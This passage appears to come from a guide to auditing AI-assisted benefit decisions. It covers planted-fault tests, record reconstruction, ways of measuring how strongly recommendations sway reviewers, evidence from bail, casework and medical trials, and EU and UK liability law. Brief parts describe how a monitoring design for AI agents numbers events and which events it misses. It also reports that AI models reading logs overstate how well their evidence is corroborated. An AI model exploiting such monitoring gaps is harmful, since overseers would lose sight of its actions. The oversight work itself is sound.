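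Auditors should report results separately for each type of fault. Wu and colleagues planted several types in a test of ClinGuard, the control layer for hospital tasks. In one set of cases, the layer stopped all 100 proposals that relied on outdated patient data but only 37 of 100 that lacked a required earlier step. The average, 68.5%, would obscure this difference. If the benefits office's comparison caught only 37% of cut-off caveats, a sample of 3,000 with no detected faults would put the upper limit on the rate of such caveats at 0.27%, not 0.1%.

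Twenty planted faults of one type are too few to test the comparison well. Even if it catches all 20, it could still be missing up to 14% of such faults, by the formula for a clean sample. To show that it misses less than 5% of them, it would have to catch 59 out of 59.

Planted cases can also test reviewers, as airports have long done with baggage screeners. Software adds pictures of guns and bombs to X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images, and about a third had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons. The trained squirrels planted in Draft One's police reports have the same weakness,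 because officers may learn to spot absurd details instead of realistic errors.

Planting realistic faults may also make people better at finding real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to search for a letter T among Ls. People miss targets more often when targets are rare, and here only one display in ten contained a T. The students became better at detecting targets in these displays when the researchers added 50 displays with known targets and told them each time whether they had missed one. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit was largely limited to the kind planted more often. If this holds for office work, planting only wrong claim numbers will do little to help reviewers notice missing caveats.

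Staff should know that the office plants cases, but not when. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 13* likewise directs auditors to make their choice of tests unpredictable and gives unannounced checks as one way to do so.

The auditor also needs to test whether the matching program detects omissions. One way is to delete a record from a copy of the store, have someone rebuild and sign the shortened chain, and run the program on the result. Zhao proposes a similar test of the three-verdict method but has not yet run it.

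### Reconstructing one case against the clock

An office can have all the right records and still be unable to put them together when a claimant appeals. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* suggests a regular exercise in which a team reconstructs one recent case within a fixed time. It gives 72 hours as a possible starting point, with more or less time depending on the risk. The file should contain:

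1. what went into the system, what came out, what people changed and what happened next, all with times
2. the versions of the model, instructions and settings in use that day
3. the inputs that shaped the result, and their sources
4. the person responsible for the review, the checks they made and any later changes to the system

For claim 4417, the team would have to produce the signed recommendation with its score of 0.596, redraw the page, find the employer's letter, and link the reviewer's decision to the letter granting the claim. Someone who has never worked on the claim should then be able to follow the file without help.

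The auditor should choose the case and note every point where the team had to ask a colleague what happened. Each marks a gap in the records that will be harder to fill once that colleague leaves. Recent, simple cases are too easy, so some exercises should use a claim from before the last software update.

The team should also mark who or what wrote the record behind each statement. In a study by Dai and colleagues, AI models that read logs overestimated the share of their evidence that rested on more than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. An employee could make a similar mistake by counting a display log and a reviewer's entry as two confirmations when the same program wrote both.

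If a team misses the deadline, this shows a weakness in the records but does not prove wrongdoing. The office should assign someone to fix the weakness and then repeat the exercise. A successful exercise shows only that the office could reconstruct that case, so it cannot replace matching or sampling.

### Symptoms and likely causes

| What the auditor finds | Likely causes | What to check next |
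|---|---|---|
| A letter has no decision record | The log failed, or someone wrote the letter outside the case system | Whether the unmatched letters share a date or sender |
| A decision record has no letter | The letter is stuck in a queue, or the office withdrew the decision | The mail system's error list |
| Two letters match one record | A reprint, or a record reused to hide a gap | The text of both letters |
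| The numbering skips an entry | A failed write or a deletion | Backups |
| Signatures verify, but the records stop before the last letters | An incomplete export, or someone cut off the end of the log | The entry count and latest digest held outside the office |
| Thousands of signatures fail at once | The wrong public key, or a change in the canonical form | An old record that used to verify |
| One signature fails | A damaged file or an edit | The backup of that record |
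| The decision is earlier than the recommendation | Clocks that disagree, or a record written afterwards | Outside timestamps |
| Mismatches occur only near 0.600 | Rounding | All 1,001 possible scores |
| Mismatches start on one date | A new template or display program | The list of software releases |

Several of these checks are routine for government auditors. GAO's *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019), a guide from the US Congress's audit office, includes checks for duplicates, missing records and dates in an illogical order.

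Numbering works best when an outside system assigns the numbers. In *HANSARD* (2026), a design for monitoring AI agents, separate witness programs number every event on each channel they watch, so an omission leaves a visible gap. Events on other channels get no number, so a refusal that a team leader types in a word processor and posts by hand would leave no gap.

### When to stop at "undecidable"

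Managers will want a yes or a no, and they can easily mistake "we found no evidence of a problem" for a yes. GAO's guide also includes a third result, "undetermined reliability", for data that the auditors can't assess. An audit of the benefits office should report "undecidable" in four situations, unless it has already found a violation that contradicts the claim.

*No independent record covers the events.* If the case system also posts the letters and keeps the only list of them, the auditor cannot support a claim that the records are complete, even by checking more signatures.

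*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. If the log doesn't record each reviewer's authority, and no other record does, nobody can tell whether only authorised staff granted claims.

*Lost evidence could change the verdict.* The PCAOB's test is to count the unexamined items as faulty and see whether the conclusion changes. Suppose 20 of the 3,000 screenshots are unreadable and the rest match. Counting all 20 as mismatches puts the rate below about 0.97%, which still supports a claim of less than 1% but not one of less than 0.1%. For the stricter claim, the auditor has to find other evidence, for example by redrawing the 20 pages, or return "undecidable". The auditor should also ask why the screenshots are unreadable, since someone may have damaged them on purpose.

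Records of the display and the decision cannot establish what somebody understood, so the office should not make claims about it.

An auditor who returns an "undecidable" verdict should name the missing record and who could have kept it. Zhao treats a lost log as a finding separate from the verdict. Otherwise, an office could avoid a bad verdict by losing the relevant record.

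## Measuring how far the recommendation changed the decision

A reviewer who accepts the AI's recommendation might have made the same decision without it. So even if an audit finds that the benefits office's records are complete and that its reviewers accepted 85% of the AI's recommendations, managers can't conclude from this that the AI decides most claims.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how large that overlap can be. A judge decided whether arrested people should pay bail. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the judge received a recommendation based on the person's age, charges and criminal record. Court staff also worked out a recommendation in the other cases but didn't show it to the judge. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where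 the judge had it and 69.9% of the cases where the judge didn't.

Disagreeing with the AI does not prove that the reviewer decided independently either. The reviewer of claim 4417 granted it although the AI had proposed asking for more evidence, so the log entry is "replaced". But the AI's caveat about the March payslip may have prompted the reviewer to look for the employer's letter, and so influenced the decision.

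### What the log can count

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, recommends counting four results of human review: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts a machine error, needlessly changes a correct output, or passes an unclear case to someone else. The log supplies the recommendation and the decision, but somebody still has to establish the right answer. The benefits office could ask senior caseworkers to decide 200 old claims again without seeing what the AI or the reviewer had said. The result might look like this:

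| Result | Claims | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| AI error caught | 18 | Whether the AI's mistake drew the reviewer's attention to the right evidence |
| AI error accepted | 9 | Whether the reviewer would have made the same mistake alone |
| Correct output wrongly changed | 7 | Whether the reviewer was reacting against the AI |
| Case escalated | 6 | What the reviewer would have decided |
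| Correct output accepted | 160 | Whether the reviewer needed the AI |

Lonkar's list leaves out the last row, which is by far the largest. The counts are still useful. Reviewers caught 18 of the 27 AI errors they dealt with themselves, and if that share fell to 10 of 27 the next year, the office should find out why. But the office can't tell how many, if any, of the nine accepted errors the recommendations caused, because it doesn't know what those reviewers would have decided without them.

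### Asking for the reviewer's judgement first

The most direct way to measure how far the recommendation changed the decision is to have the reviewer record a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation and a final decision afterward. The accounting protocol by Huang and colleagues starts this way. If the reviewer first writes "grant", sees a recommendation to refuse, and then refuses, the recommendation very probably changed the decision.

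Researchers often summarise such data as a *switch percentage*, which *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) defines as how often people change their first decision to match the AI's advice. If reviewers first disagree with the AI on 100 claims and then adopt its view on 30, the switch percentage is 30%. The measure excludes claims on which they agreed from the start because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nobody can infer reliance from them. The AI may still have affected those decisions by making a hesitant reviewer confident enough to stop checking.

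For numbers, the usual measure is the *weight of advice*, which researchers first used to study how people take advice from other people:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a reviewer first estimates a self-employed claimant's monthly earnings at 900, the AI suggests 1,200, and the reviewer settles on 1,100. The weight of advice is 200/300, or about 0.67. A weight of 0 means the reviewer ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

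The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. If the reviewer had started at 1,190 and ended at 1,180, the result would be −1, although the estimate barely moved. Averages can also mislead, because an average of 0.5 could mean that every reviewer moved halfway, or that half of them copied the AI and the other half ignored it.

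Published results on reliance are hard to compare because researchers use the same words differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes three competing schemes for classifying reliance. If a person starts with a wrong answer, gets correct advice and follows it, this is "appropriate reliance" under one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" under another. If the person and the AI both start out wrong and the answer stays wrong, the traditional label is "over-reliance", although the person made the mistake before seeing any advice. An office would do better to report plain counts than to use these labels.

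Recording a first judgement takes time on every claim, and it also changes how reviewers work. In normal use, a reviewer reads the file with the recommendation already on the screen. A reviewer who has just committed to "grant" may defend that decision, which would make the AI look less influential than it normally is. Or the reviewer may choose arbitrarily, knowing that the recommendation comes next.

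People shift towards an AI's answer even after committing to their own, including when the AI is wrong. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants answered questions with two options, saw a language model's answer, and answered again. Their estimated chance of a correct answer rose from 56% to 69%, while the model alone scored 75%. Participants shifted further towards the model when it was right. At the average shift, someone who started undecided would have ended up about 82% confident in a correct model answer and 69% in an incorrect one.

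Reviewers may also hide their reliance on the AI if they know a manager is watching. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers whose use of AI advice was visible to a human resources evaluator relied on it less than workers whose use was private. To bring the private group's reliance down to the same level, the researchers had to overrule 14% of the recommendations that group had accepted. A benefits office that publishes switch percentages for named employees should therefore expect the percentages to change, even if the AI's real influence does not.

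### Withholding the recommendation at random

A second design leaves the reviewer's work on most claims unchanged but hides the recommendation on the rest, which are chosen at random. The system still produces, validates and signs a recommendation for every claim, and the display log records which recommendations were hidden. Because the selection is random, the claims with and without a displayed recommendation should be a similar mix, so a difference in decisions too large to be chance must come from showing the recommendation.

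The benefits office should label the blank page "Recommendation withheld at random for evaluation" so that caseworkers don't assume another reason. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI financial adviser displays "No advice available" on two of eight tasks. The experimenters had told participants who used this adviser that it gives advice when it judges that its input would help. A caseworker who believed the same of the office's AI could take a blank page as a hint that the claim was easy or that the AI was unsure.

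Take only the claims where the AI recommends refusal. Suppose caseworkers refuse 80% of them when they see the recommendation and 60% when the office withholds it at random. Each claim belongs to one of four groups, whose shares are:

- $a$: the caseworker refuses either way
- $b$: the caseworker refuses only with the recommendation
- $c$: the caseworker refuses only without it
- $d$: the caseworker grants either way

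Group $c$ may seem odd, but a recommendation to refuse can lead to a grant. The AI's reasons might look so weak that the caseworker checks the file again and finds the missing document. The two refusal rates give

$$a + b = 0.80, \qquad a + c = 0.60, \qquad a + b + c + d = 1$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $b = 0.20 + c$. Subtracting the first from the third gives $c + d = 0.20$, so $c$ lies between 0 and 0.20. It follows that

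$$0.20 \leq b \leq 0.40$$

Caseworkers who see the recommendation refuse 80% of the claims, so the share of those refusals that would not have happened without it lies between 0.20/0.80 and 0.40/0.80, or between 25% and 50%. If the recommendation never turns a refusal into a grant, $c$ is zero and the share is exactly 25%. For 100 claims, the two extremes look like this:

| What the caseworker does | Recommendation never prevents a refusal | Recommendation prevents as many refusals as the data allow |
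|---|---|---|
| Refuses either way | 60 | 40 |
| Refuses only with the recommendation | 20 | 40 |
| Refuses only without it | 0 | 20 |
| Grants either way | 20 | 0 |

Both columns produce 80 refusals with the recommendation and 60 without. A larger trial would estimate the 80 and the 60 more precisely, but it could not tell the columns apart. For any refusal rates $p_1$ (shown) and $p_0$ (withheld), the range is

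$$\frac{\max(0,\ p_1 - p_0)}{p_1} \ \leq\ \text{share} \ \leq\ \frac{\min(p_1,\ 1 - p_0)}{p_1}$$

The rates also have sampling error. With 500 claims in each group, a measured difference of 20 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 26 points.

These measurements cannot show whether the recommendation changed the decision on a particular claim. Suppose a claimant whom the office refused in May asks whether the AI caused the refusal. The caseworker decided the claim once, with the recommendation on the screen, so nobody can observe what they would have decided without it. Even if the share is exactly 25%, the claim could be one of the 60 in every 100 that the caseworker would have refused anyway or one of the 20 that depended on the AI, and the log entries would look the same. Asking the caseworker to decide again does not help, because they remember the recommendation. A colleague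 could decide the claim without seeing the recommendation, but that would show what the colleague thinks. A provisional decision recorded before the recommendation appeared would be much better evidence.

### Comparing reviewers and periods

An office that cannot withhold the AI's recommendations can compare reviewers who use the AI with those who do not, or the months before and after its introduction. This takes little work because the records already exist, but other things usually differ as well. In 2014, Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, switched to the Public Safety Assessment, the risk score later tested in Dane County. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* reports the effects of the score together with those of related policy changes, and a simple comparison of years cannot separate them. In Dane County, all eligible defendants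 in custody were to get a score from 3 January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*), so comparing 2019 with 2020 there would mix the score's effect with that of the pandemic.

Comparing claims just above and just below a threshold is cleaner. In the benefits office, a claim scoring 0.599 and one scoring 0.600 are nearly identical, but only the second gets a recommendation to refuse. If reviewers refuse many more claims just above the threshold than just below it, the recommendation is probably the cause. However, this measures the recommendation's influence only on borderline claims, where it may be unusually strong. Accidental errors can also help, as when the faulty scores in Allegheny County let researchers compare the displayed score with the correct one.

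Time matters even in a randomised trial, because people adapt to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this. Caseworkers who have used the AI for a year may have learned to trust it, learned to ignore it, or lost some of their own skill. When the office withholds one recommendation from them, they do not go back to being people who never had an AI. Suppose caseworkers refuse these shares of similar claims:

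| Caseworker's experience | Recommendation on this claim | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Has never used the AI | Withheld | 50% |
| Has never used the AI before | Shown | 62% |
| Has used it for a year | Shown | 75% |
| Has used it for a year | Withheld | 58% |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects on outcomes such as patients' health, and the definitions work equally well for refusals. The *immediate* effect of seeing a first recommendation is 12 points here, and the *habituation* effect of a year's use adds another 13. Together they make up the *global* effect of 25 points, the difference between an office with the AI and one without. The *skilling* effect is the 8 points that remain once the recommendation is gone. An office that occasionally withheld recommendations from its experienced staff would compare 75% with 58% and report an influence of 17 points, 8 short of the global effect.

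The proposed solution is to randomise caseworkers instead of cases. Some always have the AI, some never do, and others gain or lose access on different dates. This design separates all four effects but needs many caseworkers, and dividing them into users and non-users can measure the global effect more efficiently. An office with a dozen reviewers would get very imprecise results from either design. It is probably better off withholding recommendations claim by claim and stating that the figure describes staff who already know the AI.

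### The pretrial trial in Dane County

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the design of the Dane County trial. They believe it was the first real-world randomised trial of risk scores in judges' decisions. The Public Safety Assessment rates an arrested person's risk of missing court and of new criminal activity, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. A fixed formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court and costs nothing.

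A clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and staff gave the judge a printout with the scores and the recommendation only if the number was even. Prosecutors could not control whether a case got a printout because they did not know which number came next. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job and family.

The preliminary data cover 1,891 people whose first hearing fell in the first twelve months of the trial. Imai and colleagues found that the printout had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The judge chose a signature bond for 705 of the 948 people in the group with the printout and 705 of the 943 in the group without it.

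The overall rates were nearly equal because the recommendation moved decisions in both directions and the effects cancelled out. In the counts from Ben-Michael and colleagues, where the formula recommended cash bail, the judge set it in 173 of 335 cases with the printout (51.6%) and in 149 of 344 without it (43.3%). Where the formula recommended a signature bond, the judge set cash bail in 11.4% of cases with the printout and 14.9% without it. A benefits office that looked only at its overall refusal rate could miss similar effects.

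By the formula used in the 80% and 60% example, at least 16% of the cash bail decisions that followed a recommendation of cash bail would not have happened without the printout. The upper limit is 100%, because the counts are consistent with the recommendation having prompted all of those decisions and deterred the judge from cash bail in many other cases. That is implausible, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how judges behave. The worked example gave a much narrower range because its refusal rates were higher.

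It is harder to find out whether the decisions got better, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. This is called the *selective-labels problem*. If the judge sets cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond. Similarly, the benefits office can check granted claims later and count the wrong payments, but it rarely learns which refused claimants were entitled to money unless they appeal. If the AI made caseworkers refuse more claims, the error rate among granted claims might fall even if most of the extra refusals were wrong.

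Randomisation gets round part of this. The preliminary counts in Imai and colleagues show how:

| | Printout withheld (943 cases) | Printout shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then new criminal activity | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new criminal activity | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The judge can make two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who then offends, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Only the first can be observed. The share of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, $q$, is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because they were formed at random. The share who got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble was 52.4% without the printout and 53.1% with it. Subtracting each figure from $q$ gives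 the share who got cash bail unnecessarily, which was therefore 0.7 points lower with the printout. The share who got a signature bond and then offended was 1.1 points lower. In total, mistakes fell by about 1.7 points, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

In the journal version of the analysis, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used slightly updated data and more refined methods, and also found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions. They estimated that automatically following either the formula or Llama 3, an open language model now well behind the best models, would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than leaving the decision to the judge.

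These interim results cover around 40% of the trial's cases and a single judge. The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), had already found modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new criminal activity, 45% got a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But the report found no significant change in new criminal activity (28% of all people in the group with scores, against 27% in the other group), missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. Griffin and colleagues' best guess is that the score separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly and that bail affected the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested.

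### Caseworkers, placement officers and doctors

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most similar to the benefits office case. In mid-2025, 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance rules. Those without a chatbot got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers chose how many suggestions were wrong. Chatbots that were right 96 to 100% of the time raised accuracy by 27 percentage points, and those right 53 to 73% of the time raised it by 8.

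The caseworkers relied on the chatbot too little in some cases and too much in others. Even with the best chatbots, whose suggestions were nearly all correct, they got about a quarter of the answers wrong. On the hardest questions, a chatbot that was always right raised their accuracy from 22% to 65%. But on easy questions, where caseworkers did best on their own, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. A single average of the chatbot's influence would hide both problems. Because the researchers wrote the suggestions in advance, the results don't depend on one model's quality and should stay relevant longer than most. But the researchers asked participants not to look anything up, whereas a caseworker on the job would have the policy manual.

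Officials can also follow recommendations almost completely while keeping the final say. In a trial described by Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, the Swiss migration authority randomly gave its placement officers one of two kinds of recommendation for each refugee case from 2020 to 2023. One kind named the canton where an algorithm predicted the best overall employment, within fixed quotas, and the other named a canton drawn at random under the same quotas. The officers did not know which kind they had received. Recommending the algorithm's canton raised the share of refugees placed there by about 88 percentage points, compared with an 8-point increase in cash bail in Dane County.

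That 88-point figure measures how far officers follow recommendations in general, since they could not tell the algorithm's choice from a random one. They also had little information of their own about where a refugee would find work, whereas the Wisconsin judge had a police account of the arrest. Following the algorithm helped here. Across 2,000 cases, the share of their first three years that refugees spent in work was 2.2 percentage points higher in the algorithm's group, from a base of 22.3%. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is just above zero, and the gain was larger for refugees who arrived after the worst of the pandemic.

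In medicine, a recommendation's effect seems to depend heavily on what the doctor already knows. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggested diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists, and that biased suggestions sharply reduced the gains. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an older experiment with a similar pattern, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms beside suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers were 79.7% accurate when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% accurate when it was wrong, while very experienced readers were 82.3% and 45.5% accurate. The correct suggestions may have helped the readers, so these differences may overstate how much the wrong ones lowered accuracy compared with reading alone.

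A randomised trial in cardiology is more encouraging about human review. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of answers from a model called AMIE. They usually spotted such fabrications, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with the model than without it. The 6.5% excludes any fabrications the cardiologists missed.

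Giving doctors a good model does not guarantee that it will influence their decisions. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those without one, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. Current models are much stronger, but a doctor who doesn't consult them, or doesn't believe their answers, will gain as little from them.

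### Does withholding advice harm people?

The serious objection to random withholding is that some people get a worse decision so that others can learn something. This objection applies to a real trial that Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) ran in a large Colorado county, where teams of social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20 for about half of the families, chosen at random. The software withheld the score for the rest. Families who were reported again during the 17-month trial stayed in the same group.

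Among the 4,681 children, those in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups but chose different ones. If the scores caused the difference in admissions, withholding them left some children with injuries they might have avoided.

But nobody knew this when the trial began. The teams without the score could still look up nearly all the information behind it, and they worked as they had before the tool existed. The score might have been useless, as it apparently was for criminal justice outcomes in Dane County, or it might have led teams away from children in danger. Giving everyone an untested score would also have been an experiment, but without a comparison group to show its effect. The score became available for all children at the end of the trial.

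The objection also depends on the advice being good. In the worked example, caseworkers refused 80% of claimants when the office showed them the recommendation and 60% when it withheld it. If the extra refusals were wrong, showing the recommendation harmed claimants.

This reply gets weaker as evidence builds up. Once an office has good reason to think a recommendation prevents serious harm, it should not keep withholding it just to get a more precise figure. Withholding fewer recommendations exposes fewer people to that harm but makes the measurement less precise. With 1,000 recommendations to refuse, withholding half of them would measure the 20-point difference to within about 5.5 points either way, and withholding a tenth would measure it only to within about 10.

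The benefits office can use a compromise because a decision takes effect only when the letter goes out. On claims in the withheld group, the caseworker decides without the recommendation, and the software then displays it before the letter is sent. The caseworker can change the decision, and the office keeps both versions. The office can still compare the provisional decisions with those of the group that saw the recommendation from the start, and every claimant gets any benefit the AI's advice offers. Caseworkers will know that the advice is coming and may take less care over the provisional decision, so a colleague should check some of those decisions against the file. A hospital emergency department or a child-protection team facing an immediate danger has no such gap between deciding and acting, and should withhold advice only while it is genuinely unsure whether the advice helps.

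## Who is held responsible when an AI drafts and a person signs

An office can measure how strongly its AI influences decisions and still not know who should be held responsible for a bad one. Suppose the reviewer of claim 4417 sees the original faulty page, which shows "0.60" and only half of a caveat. The reviewer thinks the score has reached the refusal threshold and refuses the claim. The claimant was entitled to the money and falls behind on the rent before winning an appeal. Because the AI had proposed asking for more evidence, the log lists its recommendation as "replaced". Anyone reading only that entry would conclude that a person had overruled a sound recommendation.

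"Whose fault was it?" could then mean three different things.

The template probably caused the refusal. If the screen had shown 0.596 and the full sentence about the March payslip, most reviewers would have asked for the payslip. Nobody can prove that this reviewer would have, because comparisons between groups of claims only put bounds on how often a display changes the result.

In this office, the testing team has a duty to compare every new template with signed records before release, but it skipped the comparison. The reviewer also had a duty to open the full caveat, which was one click away, before refusing.

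Liability means having to pay compensation or face other legal consequences. The claimant appeals against the office, whose name is on the letter, and in most legal systems the office would also pay any compensation. It might recover some of that money from the template's supplier if the contract allows.

So the template caused the refusal, the testers and the reviewer should each have caught the problem, and the office pays. These answers can change separately. If the page had been correct and the reviewer had ignored the caveat, the reviewer would have both caused the refusal and failed to catch the problem, but the office would still pay.

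### When the score is itself the decision

Under EU law, a score does not always count as advice to a person who then makes the decision, though organisations often describe it that way. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The law firm TLT's note *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* lists the exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it.

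The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), an EU Court of Justice judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision, but the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

One reason for the ruling, as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains, was that organisations could otherwise escape Article 22 by splitting the work, with the agency saying it only prepared the decision and the bank saying a person made it. The applicant would also struggle to get an explanation. Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* explains that the agency would not have to explain its logic to her because it had made no decision, and the bank generally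 couldn't because it lacked the information. After the ruling, the duty to comply falls on the agency as well as the lender, according to Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

The judgment depends on the German court's finding that a low SCHUFA score led to refusal by the bank "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that this finding turns the score into a decision. The court set no percentage.

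Records of overrides could supply this kind of fact if the office counts overrides of refusals separately. Suppose an AI recommends granting 1,600 claims and refusing 400. Reviewers follow 1,360 of the recommendations to grant and 392 of those to refuse. Overall they follow 87.6% of the recommendations, so the office has 248 overrides to show a court. But they follow 98% of the recommendations to refuse, and the court in the SCHUFA case was looking at refusals.

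Even a 98% acceptance rate would not prove that reviewers rely on the score, since the claims may have been too weak to succeed anyway. Comparing these decisions with ones where the recommendation was randomly withheld would help answer that question, as would reviewers' reasons that cite documents the AI never received. If the reviewers accepted those 392 recommendations in bulk, or within four seconds each, the office would struggle to argue that its staff made the decisions. An office that expected this scrutiny might encourage a few token overrides, so a court should look at what the overrides were for as well as how many there were.

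For a benefits office, the ruling matters most if an outside company calculates the scores, because that company could then be the one making automated decisions. The law firm Michalsons notes that the SCHUFA case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allows such scoring.

British law has since adopted a test that also depends on what the reviewer does. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in taking it, so a reviewer's name on the entry would not be enough. Whoever applies the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which includes scoring people automatically.

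### The right to an explanation

The EU Court of Justice ruled on credit scoring again on 27 February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of which of her personal data the system had used and how. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might meet this duty, but handing over a complicated formula would not. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

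That right depends on Article 22, so an organisation can still dispute it by pointing to a human decision. Article 86 of the AI Act closes much of this gap because it covers decisions taken on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, even if a person made them. Anyone affected can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 excludes systems for critical infrastructure and applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

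Article 86 belongs to a part of the Act that generally applies from 2 August 2026. But the rules defining a high-risk system are in the chapter that the 2026 amendment postponed, together with the logging duties, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. Until then, an organisation could plausibly argue that no system falls under Article 86. The safest assumption for a benefits office is that claimants can rely on the right from 2 December 2027 and may try to use it earlier.

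For the wrongly refused claim, an honest explanation might read: "The system scored your claim 0.596, just below the level for refusal, and proposed asking for your March payslip. Because of a software fault, the reviewer saw 0.60 and only part of the proposal's caveat. The reviewer refused the claim." The office would need a record of the display to write the second sentence, and it could not truthfully add that the fault caused the refusal.

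### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

How ordinary people assign blame also matters, because in some countries a jury decides whether a professional was careless. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in the journal NEJM AI. They had 1,334 US adults read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

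The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. In one version the radiologist worked without it. In two versions the AI had also missed the abnormality, and in two it had found it. For each pair, one version included the AI's error rate. These are the shares who sided with the patient when the case gave no error rate:

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
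| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist looked clearly worse when the AI had found the abnormality. It helped little if the AI had missed it too, since the small differences from the first row could easily be due to chance. Bernstein interprets the results to mean that missing something an AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

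Participants sided with the patient less often when they were told the AI's error rates, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports. In the brain bleed case, telling them that half of the AI's alarms were false lowered the share siding with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%. When the AI had missed the bleed, telling them that only 1% of its all-clears were wrong lowered the share from 50.0% to 34.0%. Both effects were smaller in the cancer case.

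Participants knew from the start that the patient was ill, so the AI's warning looked obviously right to them. But a radiologist who sees as many false alarms as true ones has good reason to overrule some of them. Nobody can fairly judge an override without knowing the error rates the reviewer had been given at the time, so an office should keep a record of those rates for each kind of recommendation.

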